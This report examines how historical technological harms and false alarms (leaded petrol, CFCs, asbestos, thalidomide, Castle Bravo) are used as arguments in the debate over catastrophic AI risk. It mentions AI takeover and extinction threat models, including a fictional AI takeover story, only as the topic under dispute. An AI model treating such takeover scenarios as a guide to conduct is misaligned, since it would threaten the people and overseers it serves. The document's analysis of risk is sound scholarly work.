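# Arguments from past technological harms in debates over catastrophic AI risk

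## The dispute and the ways history enters it

Both sides of the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe regularly argue from the history of technology. People who fear such a catastrophe point to leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in older refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer), which companies went on selling for decades before governments intervened. People who doubt it point to the famines, nuclear wars and resource shortages that respected thinkers predicted but that never happened.

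Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the fearful view to the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than people, it will kill everyone on Earth. The book's twelfth chapter, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", has a parable about Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed leaded petrol. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe.

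Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, instead groups the fear of AI with earlier forecasts that technology was about to end civilisation. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) surveys a century of them. After the First World War, statesmen expected bombing from the air to end civilisation. Later generations expected radioactive fallout to do so, then overpopulation, exhausted mines and poisoned rivers, then a "nuclear winter" of soot blocking the sun, and after that a planet too hot to live on. Civilisation has survived. Landau-Taylor names Yudkowsky as the main source of the latest forecast, that AI will end it.

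Neither side rests its case on its list of past cases. Landau-Taylor grants that every prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend, and even accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer to the question *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?* with "Yes", but add that some dangers are real and that no shortcut, such as ignoring every warning or believing every warning, can replace looking at the details of each case. Both sides therefore recommend looking at the details but keep telling the stories, which leaves open what the stories can add.

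### Who disagrees, and about what

In this report, advocates are people who argue that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and sceptics are people who argue that this risk is very small or badly supported. Sceptics are a mixed group. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reserve the word for people who accept that AI poses some danger but doubt its extent, and they call people who dismiss the danger "denialists". Many sceptics do worry about AI. The journalist Carl Franzen, for example, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people (*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026).

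The AI at issue is called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI because its boundary is blurry, as the AI writer Jakub Kraus points out in a review of their book (Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

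Catastrophic and existential risk also need to be distinguished. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) show in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers in both camps blur the two, with examples from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an advocate, and the AI executive Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on existential risk. They prefer to keep "existential" for extinction alone. The distinction matters for arguments from history because wars and plagues that killed millions are precedents for catastrophe, but human extinction has no precedent. Leaded petrol did great damage but never came close to causing extinction.

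The dispute has become much less hypothetical. In Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, the fictional AI can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus in December 2025 called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. A proof found with AI appeared in November 2026. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. A government that sides with the sceptics will see such a treaty as an enormous sacrifice with very little benefit.

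### Harms that people missed and alarms that were false

A missed harm is a serious harm that nobody foresaw, or that some people foresaw and nobody acted on in time. A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that would not have come true even if nobody had acted on it. In environmental policy, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* uses the similar terms "false negatives" for cases in which early warnings existed and no preventive action followed, and "regulatory false positives" for cases in which governments over-regulated a minor risk or regulated one that did not exist. Those terms are a little narrower than the ones used here, which also cover harms that came with no warning and mistaken warnings that every regulator ignored.

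The clause "even if nobody had acted on it" matters a great deal in cases like CFCs. Yudkowsky and Soares cite CFCs as a real danger that an international treaty ended. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium also mentions them, when describing how industrial society solved its pollution problems with scrubbers, better landfills and substitute chemicals, many of which wealthy governments made compulsory in the 1970s. The two accounts agree on the facts, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat ozone depletion as a near miss, while Landau-Taylor makes it part of a story about predicted doom that didn't happen. By the definition above, it was not a false alarm, because the harm stopped when people acted.

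Nuclear war is harder to classify as a false alarm or an averted disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) quotes Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent, and counts it as a plainly failed prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the threat was real and that humanity acted to avert it. Both could be partly right, because Morgenthau was wrong that nothing could prevent a war, but his error doesn't show how close one came. Choosing either label requires a judgement about what would have happened without Cold War diplomacy, which nobody can test.

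In statistics, a reference class is the set of past cases someone chose as comparable to the present one, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If 5 of 100 warnings in the set came true, the base rate is 5 percent. The warning about AI could belong to several reference classes, such as "warnings about new products", "predictions that technology will end civilisation" and "warnings from the people building the technology", and there is no reason to expect them to have the same base rate.

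### Three forms of argument from history

The simplest form is the **counterexample**, such as "experts have been wrong before." A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. When readers ask why anyone would build a machine that would kill its builders, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Max Valier in the supplement. Valier was an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. His death refutes the idea that clever engineers never destroy themselves, but it can't show how often they do, let alone that AI researchers will.

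Sceptics cite counterexamples just as readily. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Ehrlich's failure shows that a confident, learned person predicting catastrophe can be wrong, but it doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's actual argument. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains about people who cite one failed prediction as proof that all predictions fail, and are then baffled to hear that others succeeded. The complaint applies equally to an advocate who thinks leaded petrol discredits every reassurance from industry.

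The **frequency** form claims more: "most alarms are false." This is the natural reading of Landau-Taylor's and Mueller's lists. If the count is fair, it gives a starting probability, which evidence about the particular case then moves. The rule for moving it is simple when chances are written as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 comparable alarms came true, so the starting odds are 1 to 19. If the technical evidence about AI is ten times more probable if the danger is real, the odds become 10 to 19, or about one chance in three. A low base rate matters, but decent evidence can outweigh it, so the argument still depends on the details of that evidence.

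Showing that most past alarms were false may also not be enough to reassure anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 5 percent chance that an alarm is true is 5,000 times as high. Sceptics can fairly reply that a society that paid for drastic measures at every 5 percent alarm would waste its money nineteen times out of twenty, and that some of those measures would do harm. How much a 5 percent chance should worry people depends on what is at stake and what prevention would cost, which a count of past alarms doesn't measure.

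Mueller jokes about forecasts like Hubinger's that if nothing has happened in ten years, the people who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can say they were 90 percent right. The arithmetic behind the joke is sound, because a quiet decade is the likely outcome under a 10 percent forecast and so barely counts against it. But if twenty separate forecasts had each given a 10 percent chance of disaster, the probability that all twenty would pass without one is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. A long list of failed forecasts can therefore discredit a *kind* of forecaster even if no single entry could, provided that the forecasts were independent and the list also includes the ones that came true.

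The third form offers a **mechanism**, a reason why harm of a certain kind escapes notice. The best example in the supplement is in a footnote about anaesthesia. By the 1950s between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from it, and the rate did not improve for more than two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an explanation from Hyman and Silver. Researchers studied anaesthetic safety extensively throughout this period, but anaesthetists had grown used to a death rate that looked excellent compared with the rest of medicine, and because deaths were rare, they took each one for an unpreventable misfortune. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and the death rate fell by a factor of a hundred.

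Yudkowsky and Soares think the same habit has taken hold in AI companies, where researchers casually swap estimates of the probability of doom and Amodei can speak calmly of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong. An argument of this form has an advantage over a tally, because people can check whether the cause is at work now by looking at what AI developers compare their risks with and what those developers do after a near miss. At best, though, it would show that developers are likely to tolerate more risk than they should, without showing how large the risk is.

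Sceptics also propose mechanisms, in their case for how predictions of catastrophe spread. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor describes thinkers working out that some trend would be fatal if it went far enough. In this account, a few of them then sketch a vivid version set in the near future, and activists, journalists and novelists pass it on without the caveats, so that something possible in principle comes to be seen as imminent. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that charts and simulations give such forecasts an illusory objectivity, as they did for predictions of environmental collapse in the 1970s.

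Each of these rival mechanisms would weaken a piece of evidence by moving its likelihood ratio toward one. Alarm is weak evidence of danger if it spreads whether or not the danger is real, and experts' comfort is weak evidence of safety if it grows whether or not their work is safe. Both could easily be true at once, in which case an outsider could learn little from either the alarm or the calm around AI.

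All three forms assume that the past cases resemble AI in the ways that matter. Kraus warns that analogies can suggest mistaken parallels, especially for a technology with no clear precedent, and shows how easy it is to produce more analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. One might answer, Kraus writes, that nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, while AI has so far grown out of fairly harmless chat assistants. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that using the past to dismiss the risk from AI is unreliable. That seems right, but using the past to establish the risk is no more reliable.

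### What "unexpected" can mean

Advocates often describe past harms as unexpected, and the word covers three quite different situations.

Sometimes **nobody foresaw the harm**. When manufacturers adopted CFCs around 1930, no scientist suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. Such cases are a good reason for testing and humility, and they suggest that AI might cause serious damage in a way nobody has foreseen. They don't fit the advocates' main fear well, since stories of artificial beings overthrowing humanity go back at least to the 1920 play *R.U.R.*

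Perhaps more often, some people foresaw the harm and others ignored them. *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, published by edie, describes a European Environment Agency report on 14 historical hazards, some of which were surprises and others of which involved clear evidence that the authorities disregarded. Leaded petrol was a case of disregarded evidence. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that many experts warned of the likely health effects at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925. Reviewing its cases, the agency concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information, and it repeats this in *Science for precautionary decision-making*. If that is right, better forecasting would not have saved many of these victims.

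Sometimes **people foresaw the harm and accepted it**, as the anaesthetists did. Accepting a risk can be reasonable when the alternative is worse, as surgery without anaesthesia was. But it matters who accepts the risk, and the patients had no say in what counted as a normal death rate.

A single case can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on whose expectations are considered. The experts of 1925 expected harm from leaded petrol, Midgley apparently convinced himself not to expect it, and a motorist in 1950 had probably never thought about it. Warnings about AI are already public, and some come from the people building it, so a catastrophe of the kind Hubinger describes could no longer be one that nobody foresaw. The closest historical comparisons would be cases in which somebody gave a warning, including those in which the warning turned out to be wrong.

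## What happened in the cases most often cited

People arguing about AI regularly cite leaded petrol, CFCs, asbestos, the drug thalidomide and the Castle Bravo nuclear test, often as harms that took everyone by surprise. In most of these cases somebody had given a warning of some kind, though some warnings came decades earlier than others, and some were about a different harm from the one that eventually did the most damage.

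The main survey of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. For the first volume, the editors chose fourteen well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment about which researchers knew enough to judge how governments had coped. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what future decision-makers could learn. The first volume leaves out thalidomide and lead, though the second has a chapter on leaded petrol.

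All fourteen cases are missed harms. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution but got none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency returned to this gap in its later study of false alarms. As the agency points out, many of the authors had taken part in the events they describe. They knew their subjects extremely well but were hardly neutral. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, discovered the hole in the ozone layer, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the one on asbestos, helped set up the first register of an asbestos cancer.

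### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors was trying to overtake Ford with more powerful cars, but the engines suffered from "knock", in which the fuel ignited too abruptly, shaking the car and wasting energy. Thomas Midgley, who worked at the company's research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, spent about five years looking for a cure. According to Johnson (2023) in *The New York Times*, the team found one in December 1921, when a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead silenced a badly knocking test engine. A filling station in Dayton began selling the new fuel in February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl, which avoided the word "lead".

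Midgley knew of an alternative to lead. In October 1921 he drove to a meeting of engineers in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol, and he told them how cleanly alcohol burned. The drawback was the price, which he put at two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste. By April 1925, with money already invested in lead, he and his superior Charles Kettering were telling the public that no other material known to science would do the job. The historian Bill Kovarik recounts this reversal in a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter.

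Lead builds up in the body. It damages children's developing brains at doses too low to cause obvious illness, and researchers have found no level that is clearly safe.

The first warning about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In a letter of October 1922, quoted in Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets, and called this "a serious menace to the public health." The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the industry whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that it had considered the question seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. The makers therefore knew that lead was a poison and that they had no measurements to show the public was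 safe. General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines for animal experiments, under a contract that eventually gave the newly formed Ethyl Corporation a veto over what the bureau published.

In late October 1924, 5 of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from overwork. At least six more men had died at two other plants. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead at a press conference. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline.

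The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925, and much of the day's argument was about the burden of proof. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted the companies to prove the fuel harmless before they sold it. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's foremost authorities on lead, said one could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation replied that motor fuel was essential to civilisation and that the additive was an "apparent gift of God". He asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

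Rosner and Markowitz report that most public health professionals disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton. They thought it unfair to ban a product without definite proof of harm, especially when oil seemed to be running short. Emery Hayhurst, of the Ohio Department of Health, argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed some poisonings. He was also a consultant for the Ethyl Corporation. In a private letter, he agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public using lead, but said he feared human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

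Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers. After seven months the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause illness that such a short study could not detect, and it urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive. The burden of proof thus strongly favoured the industry, which could sell the fuel until somebody proved harm and controlled the research that might have proved it.

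Robert Kehoe, the scientist who led that research, compared exposed workers with other men at the same plant, and later with farmers in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in all of them and concluded that it was natural, and therefore harmless at those levels. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination everywhere while working out the age of the Earth, argued in 1965 that none of Kehoe's comparison groups had been unexposed. Patterson estimated that industry had raised the lead in people's bodies to about 600 times its pre-industrial level.

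Commerce and health both played a part in ending the use of leaded petrol. In 1970 General Motors decided to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and so wanted lead out of petrol. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce it to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and the EPA won on appeal in 1976. Over the next four years the use of lead in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, remarks that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to get it out. The rest of the world took longer, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol in 2021 (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021).

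The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. This modelled figure must be very uncertain, but there is little doubt that the harm was enormous. A conservative estimate in The Nation, an American magazine, was that leaded petrol exposed about 68 million young children in the United States to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987. The exposure was largely reversible, since blood lead fell as soon as refiners added less lead to petrol. But the damage to children's brains is mostly permanent, and a good deal of the lead is still in the soil.

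### CFCs

Early refrigerators ran on gases that were poisonous, flammable or both. Johnson describes a leak of one, methyl chloride, that killed 15 people in Chicago in July 1929. Legislators were considering a ban on refrigerators in homes. Kettering had asked Midgley for a safer gas the year before, and within hours Midgley's team had the idea of combining carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the resulting gas in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Unlike the handwashing, this was a fair demonstration. By 1935 manufacturers had sold eight million refrigerators that used the gas, and in the following decade they also put it in spray cans.

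CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and that turned out to be the problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases ended up. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a page by the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, outlines the process:

1. Air currents carry the intact CFC molecules up into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most of the ozone.
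2. The sunlight there includes energetic ultraviolet rays that never reach the ground. They split the molecule and release a chlorine atom (Cl).
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then repeat the process from the third step. It acts as a catalyst, and a single atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more of both.

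CFCs before 1974 are a strong example of ignorance, in the sense used in *Twelve late lessons*, the synthesis chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume. *Twelve late lessons* defines ignorance as a state in which some of the possible outcomes have not occurred to anybody. Under risk, people know the outcomes and their probabilities, and under uncertainty they know the outcomes but can't assign probabilities. The agency thinks there were still clues, since CFCs were new to nature, lasted for a very long time and spread everywhere. It may be too much to expect the chemists of 1930 to have acted on those clues. If they had rejected CFCs on those grounds, refrigerants that were already killing people would have stayed in use.

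After 1974, CFC makers could no longer claim to be unaware that their products might damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest, called the theory unproven, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with compelling the EPA to act long before the science was settled. The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978. DuPont lobbied against further rules in the early 1980s and cut back its search for substitutes.

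In 1985 Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted such a hole. The reactions that Molina and Rowland had described implied a slow thinning, mostly at high altitudes. Researchers soon traced the hole to further chlorine reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause but underestimated its effect. The discovery of the hole also owed a lot to luck, because the measurements came from general research done for another purpose.

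DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs in 1986. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, whose first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont refused a request from three US senators to stop making the gases. Later that month a scientific panel organised by NASA reported ozone loss well beyond Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out production. The company stood to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors, so self-interest probably influenced its position. Later amendments to the protocol turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

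Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, which is quick compared with the other pollutants here. A presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) gives an estimate that action since 1987 will have prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The harm that did occur is harder to count. The ozone layer can recover, but slowly, because some CFCs last for more than a century. In 2023 the United Nations expected a full recovery in about forty years. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

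### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Manufacturers put it into boiler insulation, building materials, brake linings and many other products, some of which saved lives. But working with asbestos releases a fine dust. Inhaling the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year.

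*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces the first official warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A colleague had put the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like broken glass. A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a patient of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people from the same workroom, a claim nobody checked. In 1906 a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

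British inspectors finally carried out a proper health study of asbestos workers in the late 1920s, and found asbestosis in 66 percent of those with twenty years or more in the industry. The government brought in dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover the people who installed asbestos, who were often at greater risk. Between 1931 and 1968 the authorities prosecuted only two offenders.

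The cancers came to light later. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a British asbestos company, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. Doll found that those with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the company's directors tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma and traced all but two to asbestos. Some of the victims had merely played on waste dumps as children. Even then, people outside the industry also opposed a ban. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered.

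Gee and Greenberg blame much of the delay on what they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases usually take between 10 and 40 years to appear, so any study of sick workers reflects the dust levels of decades earlier. Factories had usually become cleaner since then, and their owners could say that today's workers were safe. Nobody could refute this for another twenty years or more, and by then the owners could make the same claim again. Murray himself had told a government inquiry in 1906 that the disease was less likely because employers now took more trouble over dust. Visitors to a factory would also hear about all the healthy old men who came to the annual pensioners' party, which was misleading because the workers who had died were not there.

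Britain adopted a full ban on asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and the European Union followed in 1999, giving its members until 2005 to comply. The United States did not ban the last type still in use there until 2024. Gee and Greenberg give a 1999 estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. They also cite a Dutch calculation that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The World Health Organization now puts deaths from asbestos at work at more than 200,000 a year worldwide. The damage is irreversible for people who have already breathed in the fibres, and a great deal of asbestos is still in buildings.

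### Thalidomide

*Key Lessons from the History of Science and Technology* (Green, 2001), a report for New Zealand's environment commissioner, describes inventions that spectacularly fulfilled their early promise until unforeseen harms emerged. Thalidomide went through that cycle in four years.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal put thalidomide on the market in October 1957 as a sedative. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could easily kill in an overdose, but Grünenthal's researchers could not find a dose of thalidomide that killed their laboratory animals. The company advertised the drug as completely safe and sold it in West Germany without a prescription. Women in dozens of countries took it during pregnancy for sleeplessness or morning sickness.

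Grünenthal had not tested thalidomide on pregnant animals. The law did not require such tests, and though some companies ran them, they were not yet routine. It later became clear that even a single dose between roughly the third and fifth week after conception, when many women don't know they are pregnant, could stop a child's arms and legs from forming. The usual tests might well have missed this. Rats and mice, unlike rabbits and monkeys, are largely resistant to the effect, so a careful company that used only rats could have concluded that the drug was safe.

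The warnings that reached Grünenthal were about nerve problems in adults. From 1959 doctors reported patients with numbness in the hands and feet, and the company played the reports down. Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, described four such cases in the *British Medical Journal* at the end of 1960. Nobody had predicted that thalidomide would cause malformations, although scientists already knew that some chemicals could harm a foetus.

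The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In February 1961 she read Florence's letter and wondered whether a drug that damaged the nerves of adults might also harm a foetus. That May she asked the company for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, but it had none. The company complained repeatedly to her superiors about the delay.

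Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe, although she did not know that it caused birth defects. Henderson had wanted the government to do the same with leaded petrol in 1925, but Kelsey, unlike him, had a law that let her insist on proof of safety.

In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to a wave of malformed babies, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug within two weeks. The Australian obstetrician William McBride had reached the same conclusion independently. By the usual estimate, about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, and many of them died in infancy. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, some from samples that Richardson-Merrell had given to more than a thousand doctors for supposed trials. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to prove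 that their drugs worked. Withdrawing thalidomide stopped almost all new cases within a year, but the survivors have lived with their injuries ever since.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. An earlier device had used liquid fuel that needed a refrigeration plant, and this one tested a solid fuel that would make a bomb light enough for an aircraft to carry. The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

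The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and most of the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron in its nucleus. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

The designers counted on this reaction. They expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, because they thought it would simply absorb a neutron and decay too slowly to matter in an explosion. But the neutrons in a hydrogen bomb are fast enough to break lithium-7 apart:

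lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

More than half of the lithium was therefore fuel that the designers had left out of their calculation. The reaction also releases a neutron, which can split uranium atoms in the bomb's casing. This fission added to the yield and the fallout.

Radioactive coral dust fell on more than 200 Marshall Islanders to the east and on American weathermen stationed nearby. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. The US Navy took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll.

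There is no record of anyone warning the designers about lithium-7, and their mistake was an honest one. But the commanders knew that the fallout was dangerous and that the wind would carry it. At a briefing around midnight before the test, forecasters told them that the winds had become less favourable, and they went ahead. In 1946 the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before much smaller tests, but this time it left them there. A 6-megaton bomb in the same wind would probably have contaminated the atoll too, though less severely.

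The physicists corrected their error within weeks, while the test series continued, and the military enlarged the danger zone. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept testing bombs in the atmosphere until a 1963 treaty banned it. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the radiation. The US National Cancer Institute has estimated that fallout from all the American tests in the Marshall Islands, of which Castle Bravo's was by far the worst, will cause about 170 cancers among the islanders.

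### Which of the harms were unexpected

The claim that experts had predicted these "unexpected" harms is truest of leaded petrol, because Clark described the danger to the public before the first sale. Deane's warning about asbestos reported injuries that had already happened, which should have made it harder to ignore. The claim is true of CFCs only from 1974 onwards, and false of the malformations that thalidomide caused and the yield of Castle Bravo.

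Describing the harms of asbestos and thalidomide as "predicted" tends to hide that doctors or inspectors first reported a lesser injury, before anyone had imagined the worse one. Acting on those reports would still have prevented much of the worse injury. The European Environment Agency found that obvious short-term effects also came before less obvious chronic ones with benzene and sulphur dioxide. It cautions that this is not a general rule and gives CFCs as one exception, because they made nobody ill in the short term.

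The table sorts the five cases by the three meanings of "unexpected".

| Case | Nobody foresaw it | Some people warned and others ignored or resisted them | People knew of the risk and accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | | Slow poisoning of the public (Clark in 1922, Henderson and Hamilton in 1925) | Hayhurst, who privately shared the concern but put progress first |
| CFCs | Any ozone loss, before 1974; the Antarctic hole, before 1985 | Gradual ozone loss (Molina and Rowland in 1974), though some governments acted within a few years | |
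| Asbestos | Mesothelioma, until the mid-20th century | Lung disease in workers (Deane in 1898) | *The Lancet* in 1967, which underestimated the danger |
| Thalidomide | Malformed limbs | Nerve damage in adults (doctors from 1959) | |
| Castle Bravo | The extra yield from lithium-7 | | Fallout in an unfavourable wind |

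## The case that past harms are a warning

Advocates use cases like leaded petrol and asbestos to argue for several conclusions, some much stronger than others. The most modest is that nobody should put much trust in reassurances from the people who build a technology. The most ambitious is that growing human power has been making the world more dangerous for thousands of years, and that AI will speed this up.

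### Institutions discount warnings

The modest argument comes from the twelfth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that people have minimised and ignored catastrophic risks throughout history, and their examples include leaded petrol, the *Titanic* and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching project at the University of Texas, goes through the psychology in the chapter. The argument runs roughly like this:

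1. People in charge have often played down a danger until it killed someone, and sometimes long afterwards.
2. They had reasons to do so that had little to do with the evidence. They stood to gain money or fame by going ahead, scientists in young fields tend to be too optimistic, and people find it hard to believe in a disaster unlike any they have known.
3. The people building AI have the same reasons.
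4. Their confidence that they can handle the danger is therefore poor evidence that they can.

The lead and asbestos cases make the first premise hard to dispute. To support the second, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the novelist Upton Sinclair, who remarked that people rarely understand something when their pay depends on not understanding it. They add that people find an unthinkable disaster hard to believe in even after it has begun.

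The third premise fits AI less neatly. Sinclair's remark would lead one to expect denial, which is what the makers of leaded petrol offered. But Amodei and Hubinger warn publicly of a catastrophe while working for a company that makes its money from AI. Their position looks more like that of Hayhurst, the health official who shared the worry about lead but put progress first. (A cynic might add that talk of world-changing power is good advertising.)

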